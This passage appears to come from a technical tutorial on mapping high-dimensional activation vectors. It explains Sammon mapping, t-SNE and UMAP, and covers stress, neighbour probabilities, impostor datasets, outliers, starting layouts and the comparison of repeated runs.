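In the network where every node links to every other, all ten nodes are equally far apart, like the four equidistant points of the previous section. The search hardly improved on steepest descent there, which suggests that nearly all the remaining stress comes from having only two dimensions. For the circle, steepest descent had clearly stopped too early. But the search did not reduce the stress by more than 13% in any of the eight networks, so failures of the optimiser explained only a small part of the stress.

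The comparison is biased toward differential evolution because it sets the best of 30 runs against a single figure for steepest descent. Thirty random starts of steepest descent might have closed some of the gap. The best version of differential evolution, which adapts its own settings and divides the population into four groups, had a lower average stress over its 30 runs than steepest descent on six of the eight networks. Another version had an average stress of 6.37 on the karate club network, although its best run reached 0.0542. A map with all its dots on one spot has a stress of 1, so some of those runs failed completely.

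Global search is also slow. Kukal and Tvrdík combined eight search strategies and got promising results with fewer than 20 points, but found that the method needed a great deal of computation above 50. Tipping cites two studies in which simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts uphill steps, found layouts with low stress but took very long to run. A map of a thousand activation vectors has 2,000 coordinates to search over, so for most researchers it is more practical to run the ordinary algorithm several times from different starts.

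### Placing new vectors on a finished map

A researcher who has mapped a thousand sentences may want to see where a new one falls. PCA can place it immediately using the weights it already has. Sammon mapping produces only positions for the original points, and rerunning it with the new sentence included may move all of them.

One way to add a new point to an existing map is to keep the old dots fixed and adjust only the new one to minimise its own stress. The worked example adjusted C in this way, and any new dot can likewise end up on the wrong side of its neighbours, even when the rest of the map is perfect. Trying several starting positions for the new dot takes little computation and reduces the risk. 37steps' *SAMMONM Sammon mapping*, the manual page for a function in a pattern-recognition toolbox, describes a simpler approach that uses a linear formula to turn a new point's distances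 to the original points into a position.

Tipping's solution is a neural network, NeuroScale, that takes a vector from the full space and outputs its position on the map. The network has a set of basis functions, each centred on a point in the full space. The output of each function depends only on the distance between the input vector and that centre. It could be a Gaussian, for example, which falls off with distance. The map coordinates are weighted sums of these outputs. Training lowers the same kind of stress as before, but it adjusts the weights instead of moving the dots one by one. The trained network can place any new vector without changing the map.

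The network also gave more consistent results. In 1,000 runs on the same 45 irises, with ten broad Gaussian basis functions, the stress was always between 0.0038 and 0.0046. No run was as bad as the average ordinary Sammon map, but none reached 0.0028 either. Tipping's explanation is that bad local minima tend to be jagged maps, in which neighbouring points go to very different places, and a network with broad basis functions cannot easily produce these. When he made the basis functions very narrow, the network could move each dot almost independently, and it got stuck about as often as the original algorithm, with 19.8% of runs reaching 0.0028. With broad basis functions and a different training method, nearly half of the runs reached 0.0028.

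Such a network handles outliers poorly. When an input is far from every centre, all the Gaussian outputs are close to zero, so both map coordinates are too. Two new inputs that are unlike the training data, and unlike each other, will both land near (0, 0), possibly in the middle of an ordinary group. Anyone using such a map to look for unusual activations should therefore also check how far each new vector is from the training vectors in the full space.

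### Reading the final stress

The stress is also a weighted average of the squared proportional errors, with each pair weighted by its distance *d\**. Its square root is therefore a typical proportional error. This is about 5% for the best iris map (stress 0.0028), about 21% for the best map of the dolphin network, and about 42% for a large set of equidistant points drawn as a filled disc (stress 0.18).

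If the stress is low, most distances on the map are roughly right, especially the long ones. If two large groups are far apart on a map with a typical error of 5%, they are almost certainly far apart in the full space. This holds only for the distance measure used to make the map. Comparing stress values between methods is harder, because stress also depends on the scale of the map.

Low stress does not guarantee that any particular dot is in the right place. Suppose a thousand points are all about equally far apart, and the map reproduces every distance exactly except those to one dot, which are all wrong by 50%. Only 0.2% of the pairs involve that dot, so the stress is 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005, lower than that of the best iris map. A reader who wants to call one input an outlier needs to check its distances in the full space.

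The density of dots can mislead too. When Hughes made a Sammon map of points spaced evenly along a helix, the map correctly showed a wavy curve, but the dots crowded together at the bends. On a map of activations, such crowding could look like clusters along a smooth path.

A low stress also does not mean that only one layout fits the data. Borg and Mair (2017), in *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*, simulated data from known layouts and found many local minima that had excellent stress but differed substantially and did not recover the known layout well. The problem was particularly severe in ordinal scaling, which uses only the rank order of the distances and so constrains the dots less than Sammon mapping does. The risk is probably smaller with metric methods, but Kleczynski and Kearsley, in *Topological Initialization for Multidimensional Scaling*, also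 warn that different starts may produce maps of the same data with qualitatively different features.

Starting from PCA hides this variation. The data determine the starting layout and the algorithm has no random steps, so every run ends at the same layout, apart from rotations, reflections and rounding errors. This is a good reason to use a PCA start, because other researchers can reproduce the map. But repeating the run a hundred times gives no more evidence that the layout is the best available than running it once. Even after 1,000 random starts and a PCA start had all failed to produce a stress below 0.0028 on the iris data, Tipping wrote that nobody could be certain it was the global minimum.

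The stress reached from the PCA start can be compared with the stress reached from several dozen random starts. If no random start reaches a lower stress, a better layout is less likely, though still possible. If some reach nearly the same stress, their maps can be aligned with the PCA map to see whether the groups and gaps agree. R Documentation's *icExplore* describes a function that automates this for multidimensional scaling. It runs many random starts, aligns the resulting maps, and plots their similarity to one another along with the stress of each.

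## What t-SNE and UMAP keep and what they discard

Sammon mapping compares every distance in the data with the corresponding distance in the map. t-SNE and UMAP first convert the distances into a record of which points are neighbours, then build the map from that record alone. Any information lost in the conversion will therefore be missing from even the best possible layout.

### How t-SNE counts neighbours

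For each point *i*, t-SNE gives every other point *j* a probability that falls with its distance *d\** in the full space:

p(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d\**ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d\**ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²).

The sum runs over all points except *i*, so the probabilities for each point add up to 1. The width σᵢ sets how quickly they fall with distance. Suppose there are only three other points, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from *i*. With a width of 1, their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With a width of 3, they are about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

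Perplexity is the effective number of neighbours in such a set of probabilities. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), which equals *k* when *k* points share the probability equally. In the example it is about 1.72 for the narrow width and 2.95 for the wide one. The user chooses one perplexity, often about 30, and the algorithm searches for the width that gives each point that perplexity. The widths are therefore small where points are dense and large where they are sparse.

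This explains why, at perplexity 50, Wattenberg and colleagues got the gaps between groups of 50 points about right, but not those between groups of 200. A point in a group of 50 has only 49 other points in its group, so a perplexity of 50 requires a width large enough to reach other groups. A point in a group of 200 has enough neighbours within its own group, so the map receives almost no information about how far away the other groups are.

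Finally, t-SNE averages the two conditional probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points *n*, so that pᵢⱼ = [p(*j*|*i*) + p(*i*|*j*)] / (2*n*). These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs.

### Attraction and repulsion on the map

t-SNE computes the similarity of two dots on the map as 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance between them, then divides by the sum over all pairs to get a share qᵢⱼ. The similarity function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at long distances. Two dots must be about 10 apart for their similarity to fall to 0.01, compared with about 2.1 under a Gaussian, exp(−*d*²). The heavy tail gives moderately distant points more room on a crowded map, but it also widens the gaps between groups.

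The objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to the sum, so placing neighbours far apart makes the sum much larger. A pair with p near zero adds almost nothing, wherever its dots lie. Such pairs matter only because the q values must add up to 1, so placing two points that are not neighbours side by side leaves less of the total for real neighbours.

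Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, split the part of this objective that depends on the map into two terms. The attraction term averages log(1 + *d*²) over each point's neighbours and is lowest when all the dots coincide. The repulsion term is the logarithm of the average similarity over all pairs, and it falls as dots move apart. The resulting force between two dots is proportional to

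(pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) · *d* / (1 + *d*²).

t-SNE moves two points closer together if their share of the total similarity is larger in the full space than on the map, and farther apart if it is smaller.

Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the best t-SNE map of more than three equidistant points puts them all on the same spot. Because all the p values are equal, a perfect map needs equal q values and therefore equal distances. More than three points in a plane can be equidistant only if they all coincide. Sammon mapping draws four such points as a square, with some error, while the best t-SNE map has no error but shows them as a single dot.

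Real data are never exactly equidistant, and an ordinary perplexity usually prevents the collapse. If a thousand points are almost equally far apart and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE shrinks the widths until each point has about 30 neighbours, picked out by tiny differences in distance. Li and Mossel tested this with 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions. The final map was well spread out, but many dots lay beside dots from distant parts of the sphere.

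A bad map can result from poor optimisation rather than from the objective. Haridas and Murray ran t-SNE at perplexity 5 on 2,000 points along a straight line in three dimensions, and it broke the line into many pieces, so a reader would have seen groups that the data do not contain. Two runs reached objective values of −5.48, where lower is better. By the same formula, an evenly spaced line with adjacent dots one unit apart scores about −5.7, so a better optimiser could have avoided the breaks. The same line drawn straight at a length of only about seven units scored −1.12, because the repulsion term favours longer lines.

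### UMAP's graph and its sampled repulsion

UMAP starts by linking each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. The link from *i* to *j* has the weight

exp(−(*d\**ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ *k*, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then merges the two directions into a single weight, *v* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂, so a link is strong if either point counts the other as a close neighbour.

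The similarity of two dots on the map is *w* = 1/(1 + *a* *d*^(2*b*)), where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on how tightly the user lets dots pack. The stated objective adds up

−*v* log *w* − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *w*)

over all pairs. Each pair's term is lowest when *w* = *v*, so an ideal map would reproduce every weight.

Pushing every pair of dots apart would take too long, so UMAP works on a random sample of pairs instead. Yang (2026) describes the procedure in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*. The program picks a link with a probability equal to its weight and pulls its two dots together. It then picks a few dots at random and pushes the first dot of the linked pair away from each of them. It repeats this many times, with smaller and smaller steps.

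Sampling makes the repulsion far weaker than the stated objective requires. Most pairs are not neighbours, so their repulsion should have a weight of nearly 1. According to *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), the actual weight is only about *m* log(*k*)/*n*, which is about 0.02 for *n* = 1,000 points, *k* = 15 neighbours and *m* = 5 random points per pull. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) found that the stated weights on one dataset averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043. During much of the run, the stated objective got worse while the effective one improved.

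The weaker repulsion largely erases the differences between strong and weak links. If a pair has link weight *v* and repulsion weight *r*, the two forces balance at a map similarity of *v*/(*v* + *r*). With *r* = 0.02, a link of weight 1 gives a similarity of 0.98, and a link of weight 0.1 gives 0.83, although the stated objective would give 0.1. With *a* = *b* = 1, this places the two weakly linked dots 0.45 apart instead of 3. A real layout has to balance many pairs at once, but the calculation shows why UMAP packs neighbours so tightly, whatever their original distances. Using the full repulsion would not solve the problem, because *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* reports that it pushes the dots too far apart.

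In *ActUp*, Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2023) looked for what makes UMAP maps differ from t-SNE maps. Changing the distance function, the way the two directed similarities between each pair of points are merged, the constants *a* and *b* and other details had little effect. The decisive difference was that t-SNE normalises each similarity by dividing it by the total over all pairs, while UMAP does not. Switching only this step turned either kind of map into the other, including the typical spacing between clusters. Much of the width of a gap between clusters therefore comes from the algorithm.

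Yang argues that UMAP is a form of spectral clustering, an older technique that divides a graph into groups with few links between them. The proof is exact only if a Gaussian replaces UMAP's own similarity function. With UMAP's own function, the proof is approximate and requires linked dots to be very close together. It is still a fair guide to what UMAP keeps, which is mainly the pattern of links.

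Keeping only this pattern can hide large changes in the data. This is why UMAP's map barely showed the heavy-tailed noise that Draganov and Dohn added to a flat sheet of points. A point that the noise moves far off the sheet still has a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, so its dot stays near the others. Isomap, which measures distances along the neighbour graph and then preserves them as closely as it can, showed the noise. When they added points to their rolled-up sheet, Isomap's map stayed the same but UMAP's changed, either because the links had changed or because of UMAP's random draws.

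### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE cannot detect a constant that is added to all the squared distances. If every *d\**² grows by *C*, each exponential in the formula for p(*j*|*i*) gains the factor exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the perplexity, which means that the algorithm finds the same widths. Every possible layout then has exactly the same score as before.

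Suppose that squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, so points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 96 to every squared distance does not change the set of possible t-SNE maps, but it reduces the ratio of the distances from 2 to about 1.015. The squared distances become 97 and 100, which correspond to distances of about 9.85 and 10.

We can construct such data by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √48 for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ by √48 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 48 + 48 = 96 to their squared distance.

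The silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct groups are, falls from 0.5 to 0.015 in the example. For each point, it takes the average distance *a* to the other points in its own group and the average distance *b* to the points in the nearest other group, and computes (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

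Bergam, Snoeck and Verma use this argument in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to construct "impostor" datasets. For any data with a positive silhouette score, they can build an impostor that has the same possible maps but a score as close to zero as they like. They did this for 2,638 cells from a single-cell genetics dataset, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the real and impostor data were almost indistinguishable, though the impostor's clusters were much weaker.

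The impostor keeps the rank order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. Its groups are real in the sense that a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own group. But the map does not show whether members of other groups are twice as far away as those neighbours or only 1.5% farther. A map of activations therefore does not show whether a layer responds very differently to two topics or almost identically to both.

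Many people reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, and then the invariance is no longer exact. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

The same invariance makes nearly equidistant data unstable. A stationary map is one where the forces balance, so the optimiser can stop there. By scaling down a dataset's squared distances and adding a constant to them, Bergam and colleagues could bring them all as close to 1 as they liked without changing the dataset's stationary maps. Nearly equidistant datasets can therefore produce every stationary map that t-SNE can produce from any data. In an experiment with 200 points, they changed the squared distances by at most 1% and got strikingly different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result shows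 how little the data may need to change, but not how often random changes would have the same effect.

### Remote points and central points

t-SNE limits how far a single dot can stand out. Bergam and colleagues measure this by the width of the widest empty strip between a dot and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any stationary map with many points, however extreme the outlier in the data.

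t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points on the map, because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1. Even the most remote of *n* points therefore has at least 1/(2*n*) of the total similarity in the full space. On the map, its share shrinks towards zero as its dot moves away. Beyond some distance, attraction exceeds repulsion and the dot moves back towards the others.

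A dot more than three diameters away would still be obvious, so the theorem alone does not rule out using t-SNE to find outliers. The experiments are more worrying because the ratio seldom rose above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, the 50 fraudulent ones were outliers in the full space. PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary transactions.

A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map much more than a remote one. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters broke up. PCA still showed both groups.

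In high-dimensional data, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the centres of the clouds are 8 apart, two points of the same cloud are about 63 apart, but the added point is only about 45 from each of them. This makes it every point's nearest neighbour. It would take nearly all of each point's probability at the old widths, so t-SNE has to increase the widths to get back to the chosen perplexity. By a rough calculation for perplexity 30, the added point ends up with about half of each point's probability. The larger widths also reduce the difference between the clouds. A typical point of the same cloud used to get almost four times as much probability as one of the other cloud, and now gets only about 1.2 times as much.

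The same thing can happen with language-model data. Bergam and colleagues made a t-SNE map of 1,024-dimensional RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, and used the silhouette score to measure how well the map separated the articles into five topics. Adding 220 central points could halve the original articles' score. Adding 1,100 remote outliers did not lower it, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing map.

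The 220 points were artificial, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles in order to link the topics. Ordinary text may contain nothing as harmful, though very generic inputs could have vectors near the mean. A researcher can look for such inputs by counting how often each vector appears among the nearest neighbours of the others.

The proofs apply only to t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues repeated several of the experiments with UMAP:

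| Change to the data | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor with much weaker groups | Same possible maps | Similar clusters in different positions |
| Tiny changes to 200 nearly equidistant points | Very different maps | Very different maps |
| Central points added to two clouds | One point can break up the clusters | One point does less, but several can reshape the clusters |
| Remote outliers | Often at the edge of a cluster | Often deep inside a cluster |

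UMAP's formula explains the first row. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every unsquared distance would leave the graph unchanged. Adding a large constant to the squared distances makes the differences between distances nearly proportional to the differences between the original squared distances, and σᵢ adjusts for the change of scale. UMAP therefore keeps the same links but gives them somewhat different weights.

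### When clusters do appear

In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) were the first to prove that t-SNE separates all the clusters on the map if they are round and far enough apart in the data. The theorem applies to Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in *D* dimensions if their centres are at least about *D*^(1/4) apart. This distance is about 5.3 in 768 dimensions, but the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't be used to tell whether two particular clouds are far enough apart.

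Most versions of t-SNE begin with a phase called early exaggeration, which multiplies all the attractive forces by a constant. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that during this phase each well-separated cluster shrinks exponentially fast until it reaches a size that depends on how distinct the cluster was in the data. The paper also connects this phase with spectral clustering, and Yang later connected UMAP with spectral clustering too.

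Both results depend on conditions that ordinary use does not meet. Li and Mossel point out that the proofs let the exaggeration grow in proportion to the number of points, while in practice it is usually 12. The proofs also describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but the algorithm then runs for hundreds more steps without exaggeration. Only an informal argument supports the claim that Linderman and Steinerberger's shrinking clusters do not land on top of one another.

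Experiments suggest that the conclusion often holds anyway. Li and Mossel removed a wide band around the middle of a sphere in 20 dimensions and ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from the two remaining caps. The map correctly showed the caps as two separate clusters, but the arrangement of points within each cluster was mostly meaningless.

The guarantees are that if the data have distinct clusters, the map will show them. Clusters can also appear on a map when the data have no distinct clusters, as in the impostors and the broken line. Nor does a map without clusters prove that the data have none. Haridas and Murray describe 2021 work by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity they tried. These datasets did not meet Arora and colleagues' conditions.

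The invariance to an added constant can also be useful, because noise adds a nearly constant amount to squared distances. For the groups with squared distances of 1 and 4, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each of 768 units raises every squared distance by 2 × 768 × 0.25² = 96 on average, the same constant as in the impostor example. A method that depends on the ratio of distances would find almost no groups, but the constant doesn't affect t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In one of their experiments, the distances between points in two Gaussian clouds became more alike as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, and the t-SNE map still showed both clouds.

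t-SNE removes only the average effect of the noise. In the 768-unit example, the added amount varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 5, which is more than the difference of 3 between the groups. Many points will therefore have some wrong neighbours. There is also no way to tell from the map whether the constant was noise. If it reflects real differences between individual inputs, the layer treats every input as distinct, and the map hides this.

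### Group size, gaps and outliers

These limits matter most when researchers use a map to confirm a claim. Cashman and colleagues found that researchers in the four fields they studied use such plots to confirm claims as well as to explore data, and they warn that this can lead to spurious interpretations.

The size of a group on the map is almost useless for judging its spread in the full space. Suppose a group is so far from the others that its members' neighbours all belong to it. If all the distances within the group become ten times larger, the widths t-SNE assigns to its points do too, so the probabilities stay the same. UMAP's σᵢ has the same effect. To find out whether a layer responds more uniformly to one topic than to another, a researcher should compare the average distances within each topic in the full space.

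The size of the gap between two groups is nearly as uninformative. With a Gaussian width σ of 1, a point 5 away has a similarity of about 4 in a million before normalisation, and a point 10 away has about 2 in 10²². Both are practically zero, so t-SNE won't necessarily draw the second point farther away. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, calls distances between cell types on a UMAP map meaningless. That is slightly too strong for t-SNE, because a perplexity close to the group size can bring in some information about other groups. But the map doesn't show whether this has happened, so it is better to measure distances between groups in the original data.

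The presence of a gap is better evidence than its width. A gap often means that few neighbour links connect the two sides, which a researcher can check by counting the links in the full space. If many links cross the gap, the optimiser has probably split a single group, as it did with the straight line. If few links cross it, the groups are separate in terms of neighbours, but the difference in distance may still be tiny.

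The least reliable of these readings is whether the data have outliers. A remote vector can land inside an ordinary cluster or at its edge, so a map without stray dots can still come from data with outliers. A stray dot, in turn, may be an ordinary point that the optimiser failed to move close to its neighbours. To find unusual inputs without a map, researchers can rank the vectors by their distance to, say, their tenth-nearest neighbour in the full space.

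## How the starting layout shapes t-SNE and UMAP maps

t-SNE and UMAP work from a record of neighbours, which contains little information about how whole groups should be arranged. Much of the large-scale arrangement on a finished map therefore comes from the positions the dots had at the start. openTSNE's *Preserving global structure*, a documentation page for a t-SNE program, gives an example. Ordinary t-SNE put points of one colour, which should have been together, at both the top and the bottom of the map, and points of another colour on both the left and the right. A PCA start improved the map, and adding cosine distance improved it further.

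### Why groups stay where they start

The forces between dots weaken with distance. In t-SNE, two points that are not neighbours have a *p* value near zero, so their dots repel each other roughly in proportion to *d*/(1 + *d*²)². This is 0.25 at a distance of 1, 0.03 at 3 and 0.001 at 10. The attraction between neighbours is proportional to *d*/(1 + *d*²), which falls more slowly, from 0.5 at a distance of 1 to 0.1 at 10. But few pairs attract each other. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* that most modern t-SNE programs apply attraction only between each point and its 3 × perplexity nearest neighbours, or 90 neighbours at perplexity 30.

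If a group of sentences starts on the wrong side of another group, it tends to stay there. To change sides, its dots would have to pass through the other group, where repulsion is strongest. Only the few links that lead out of the group pull them that way, because most of a dot's neighbours belong to its own group and already lie beside it.

UMAP has the same limitation. In a UMAP map of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that dots three or more units apart hardly affected each other, and most pairs were at least that far apart. UMAP's usual starting layout is 20 units wide, so many dots start too far apart to have much effect on each other. A dot that ends up too far from its neighbours rarely moves back, which can split one real group into two false ones.

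The size of the starting layout also affects the map. Wang and colleagues took points along a curve in a plane, so that the correct map was known, and used that map as the starting layout. The forces between the dots broke the curve apart. When the team enlarged the starting layout a thousandfold, every method returned a perfect curve, because the dots were too far apart to move one another. A convincing map may therefore be little more than its starting layout, which a researcher can check by plotting the two side by side.

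### Random, PCA and spectral starts

t-SNE programs traditionally began with random positions, and PCA is the usual alternative. UMAP by default uses a spectral start, also known as Laplacian eigenmaps. This gives each point the coordinates *y* that minimise

Σ *v*ᵢⱼ (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²

for a fixed overall spread, where *v*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between two points. Linked points therefore get similar coordinates. The problem has an exact solution, which a computer can find without moving dots step by step.

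If the links form a ring, the spectral layout is a circle. If they form a straight chain, the second coordinate equals 2*x*² − 1, where *x* is the first coordinate (in suitable units), so the points form an arch. A spectral start can thus bend the map of a straight line. PCA would keep the line straight, but it can place distant parts of a rolled-up sheet on top of each other.

### Kobak and Linderman's experiment

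In 2019, Becht and colleagues argued in *Nature Biotechnology* that UMAP preserves the large-scale structure of cell data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent maps. But their t-SNE programs started from random layouts, while their UMAP program started from a spectral one. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) separated the effect of the starting layout from that of the algorithm.

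One experiment used 7,000 points on a circle, with a tiny amount of noise. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. From an informative start (PCA for t-SNE, spectral for UMAP), both recovered the circle. A tangled loop is hard to undo because each point already has most of its neighbours nearby in the map, and nothing pulls the loop as a whole into a round shape.

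Kobak and Linderman then reran Becht and colleagues' benchmark on its three datasets, which contain 320,000 to 820,000 cells, and added the two missing combinations. The first score is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map. The second score measures reproducibility by correlating cells' coordinates in maps of random 200,000-cell subsamples with the same cells' coordinates in the map of the whole dataset. The table lists the datasets in the order Samusik, Wong and Han, each named after its study's first author.

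| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

An informative starting layout raised the correlation of distances by 0.10 to 0.30. Switching between t-SNE and UMAP with the same type of start changed it by at most 0.11, and t-SNE scored higher on some datasets. Kobak and Linderman concluded that UMAP's apparent advantage came entirely from its start, and that there was no evidence that the algorithm itself preserves large-scale structure better. They recommended informative starts as the default for both methods.

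The reproducibility score is a little too low for random starts because it allows for mirror images but not for rotations. An identical map turned by a random angle would score about 0.64 on average if its dots were equally spread in all directions. Rotation alone is therefore unlikely to explain scores of 0.06 to 0.33. Informative starts score high partly because a PCA of 200,000 cells gives nearly the same starting layout as a PCA of the whole dataset.

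An earlier comparison favoring UMAP probably has the same weakness. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, mapped subsamples of a dataset of about a million cells. UMAP's map of only 5% of the cells was closer to its map of the full dataset than t-SNE's map of a subsample of any size was to t-SNE's full map. If both programs used their usual starting layouts, this comparison also failed to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the starting layout.

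An informative starting layout does not make long distances in the map reliable. On the Han dataset, the best correlation between map distances and original distances was 0.30, so a straight-line fit would explain only 9% of the variation.

### Is a PCA start enough?

Other experiments confirm that random starts are risky. Draganov and colleagues mapped several thousand points on a swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet. From a random start, neither t-SNE nor UMAP unrolled it, with or without normalised similarities. The researchers present this as a counterexample to strong claims about the methods, not as proof that they can never unroll such a sheet. Wang and colleagues found that random starts made UMAP maps of several datasets substantially worse, and that tuning the settings didn't close the gap.

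Yang offers an explanation for why UMAP maps depend on the starting layout. The spectral start exactly solves a simplified version of the problem, and the optimiser then refines that solution link by link. These small local changes can improve the details but cannot create a large-scale arrangement that was missing at the start. The explanation also implies that a longer run moves the map further from its spectral start, so the number of iterations can affect the arrangement of groups. Yang's proof covers the objective and the start, but the claim that the optimiser largely keeps the original arrangement is an informal argument.

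Researchers disagree about whether PCA provides a good starting layout. Kobak and Linderman treat it as a good start for t-SNE. Ben-Ari, Yacobi and Shaham (2025), in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP*, tested UMAP on simple curved shapes and found that a spectral start preserved their overall structure, while a PCA start did not and sometimes split a single cluster. Wang and colleagues found that both t-SNE and UMAP performed poorly on one simple curve from every start they tried.

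These findings are compatible, because Kobak and Linderman did not test UMAP with a PCA start. On their circle, PCA and the spectral method gave the same layout. PCA is a sensible start if the first two components show the main arrangement of the data, but a poor one if the data curl back on themselves or the important differences lie in later components. For text embeddings such as the Wikipedia paragraphs, where the first two components hold little of the variance, a PCA start may leave out much of the arrangement. Running the map from both starts checks for this and takes little compute.

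Draganov and colleagues accept that the starting layout helps to preserve neighbourhoods along a curved surface, but not that it explains the spacing between clusters. When they changed the starting layout on MNIST, the clusters moved relative to one another. On three other image datasets, they measured how accurately neighbouring points predicted an image's class, and changing the starting layout shifted that accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. High accuracy on this measure is therefore little evidence that the clusters are in the right places.

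### Comparing two runs

A second run may return the same map turned round, mirrored or enlarged. These differences don't matter, and Procrustes alignment removes them. *ibUMAP* (2026), which proposes a new way to compute UMAP's repulsion, uses this procedure:

1. Move each map so that its centre lies at (0, 0).
2. Divide the coordinates of each map by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives both maps the same overall size.
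3. Find the rotation, with a reflection if necessary, that minimises Σ |**x**ᵢ − R**y**ᵢ|². Here **x**ᵢ and **y**ᵢ are the positions of the same input on the two maps, and R is the rotation or reflection.
4. Measure how far apart the two dots for each input still are, and take the root mean square.

The remaining displacement shows how much the layout changed. It has no units, because step 2 rescales the maps. *ibUMAP* also calculates the share of each dot's 15 nearest neighbours that are the same on both maps. It then computes the rank correlation between the distances on the two maps.

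Displacement and shared neighbours can give opposite results when comparing two maps. Suppose a map has four round groups of 250 dots, each with a radius of 1, at the corners of a square with sides of 10. If two adjacent groups swap places intact, half of the dots move by 10 units, but nearly all keep the same neighbours. If the dots instead shuffle at random within each group, they move by only about 0.9 units on average but keep just 6% of their neighbours. Swapping the groups would mislead a reader interested in the distances between topics, while shuffling the dots would mislead a reader looking for similar sentences.

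The alignment also cannot always show which dots moved. In the example with two swapped groups, mirroring the second map would put those groups back in place and swap the other two instead, with a total squared error only 2% larger. The arrangement of the four groups has changed, but attributing the change to one pair rather than the other would be arbitrary.

The arrangement of groups usually varies more between runs than each point's nearest neighbours do. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) ran t-SNE on MNIST three times at each of several settings, once from PCA and twice from random starts. The nearest neighbours were reproducible, but a score for large-scale structure had a standard deviation of up to 0.128 between runs.

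Fixing the random seed may remove these differences. *ibUMAP* reports that runs of the standard UMAP program with the same seed were identical, while five runs without a seed never all matched. *ScaleMAP* (2026) warns that the same seed does not guarantee identical maps when several processor cores update the dots in parallel. A fixed seed helps others reproduce a figure, but a second run with that seed adds no evidence about the data.

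### Unstable dots and ensembles of maps

Most of a map can be stable while a few dots move a long way. A Wikipedia paragraph about the mathematics of a video game might have eight nearest neighbours from articles about video games and seven from articles about mathematics. Small random differences during the run could decide which group it joins. Its move would hardly affect the average displacement of a thousand dots, but it would matter a great deal to someone studying that paragraph.

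Jung, Fujiwara and Jo introduced GhostUMAP in 2024 to measure this instability. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) describes it as a method for identifying individual points that are unstable under perturbation. A simple test along these lines is to start several copies of a point at slightly different positions and let the other points move the copies without being affected by them. If the copies end up in different groups, the point's position depends largely on chance.

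Nylund and colleagues tested how stable whole UMAP maps are. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, aligned the maps and measured the Procrustes distance of every run from the first. Stability varied widely between datasets. On one artificial dataset, made of circles in three dimensions, both the number of visible clusters and the outliers changed from run to run.

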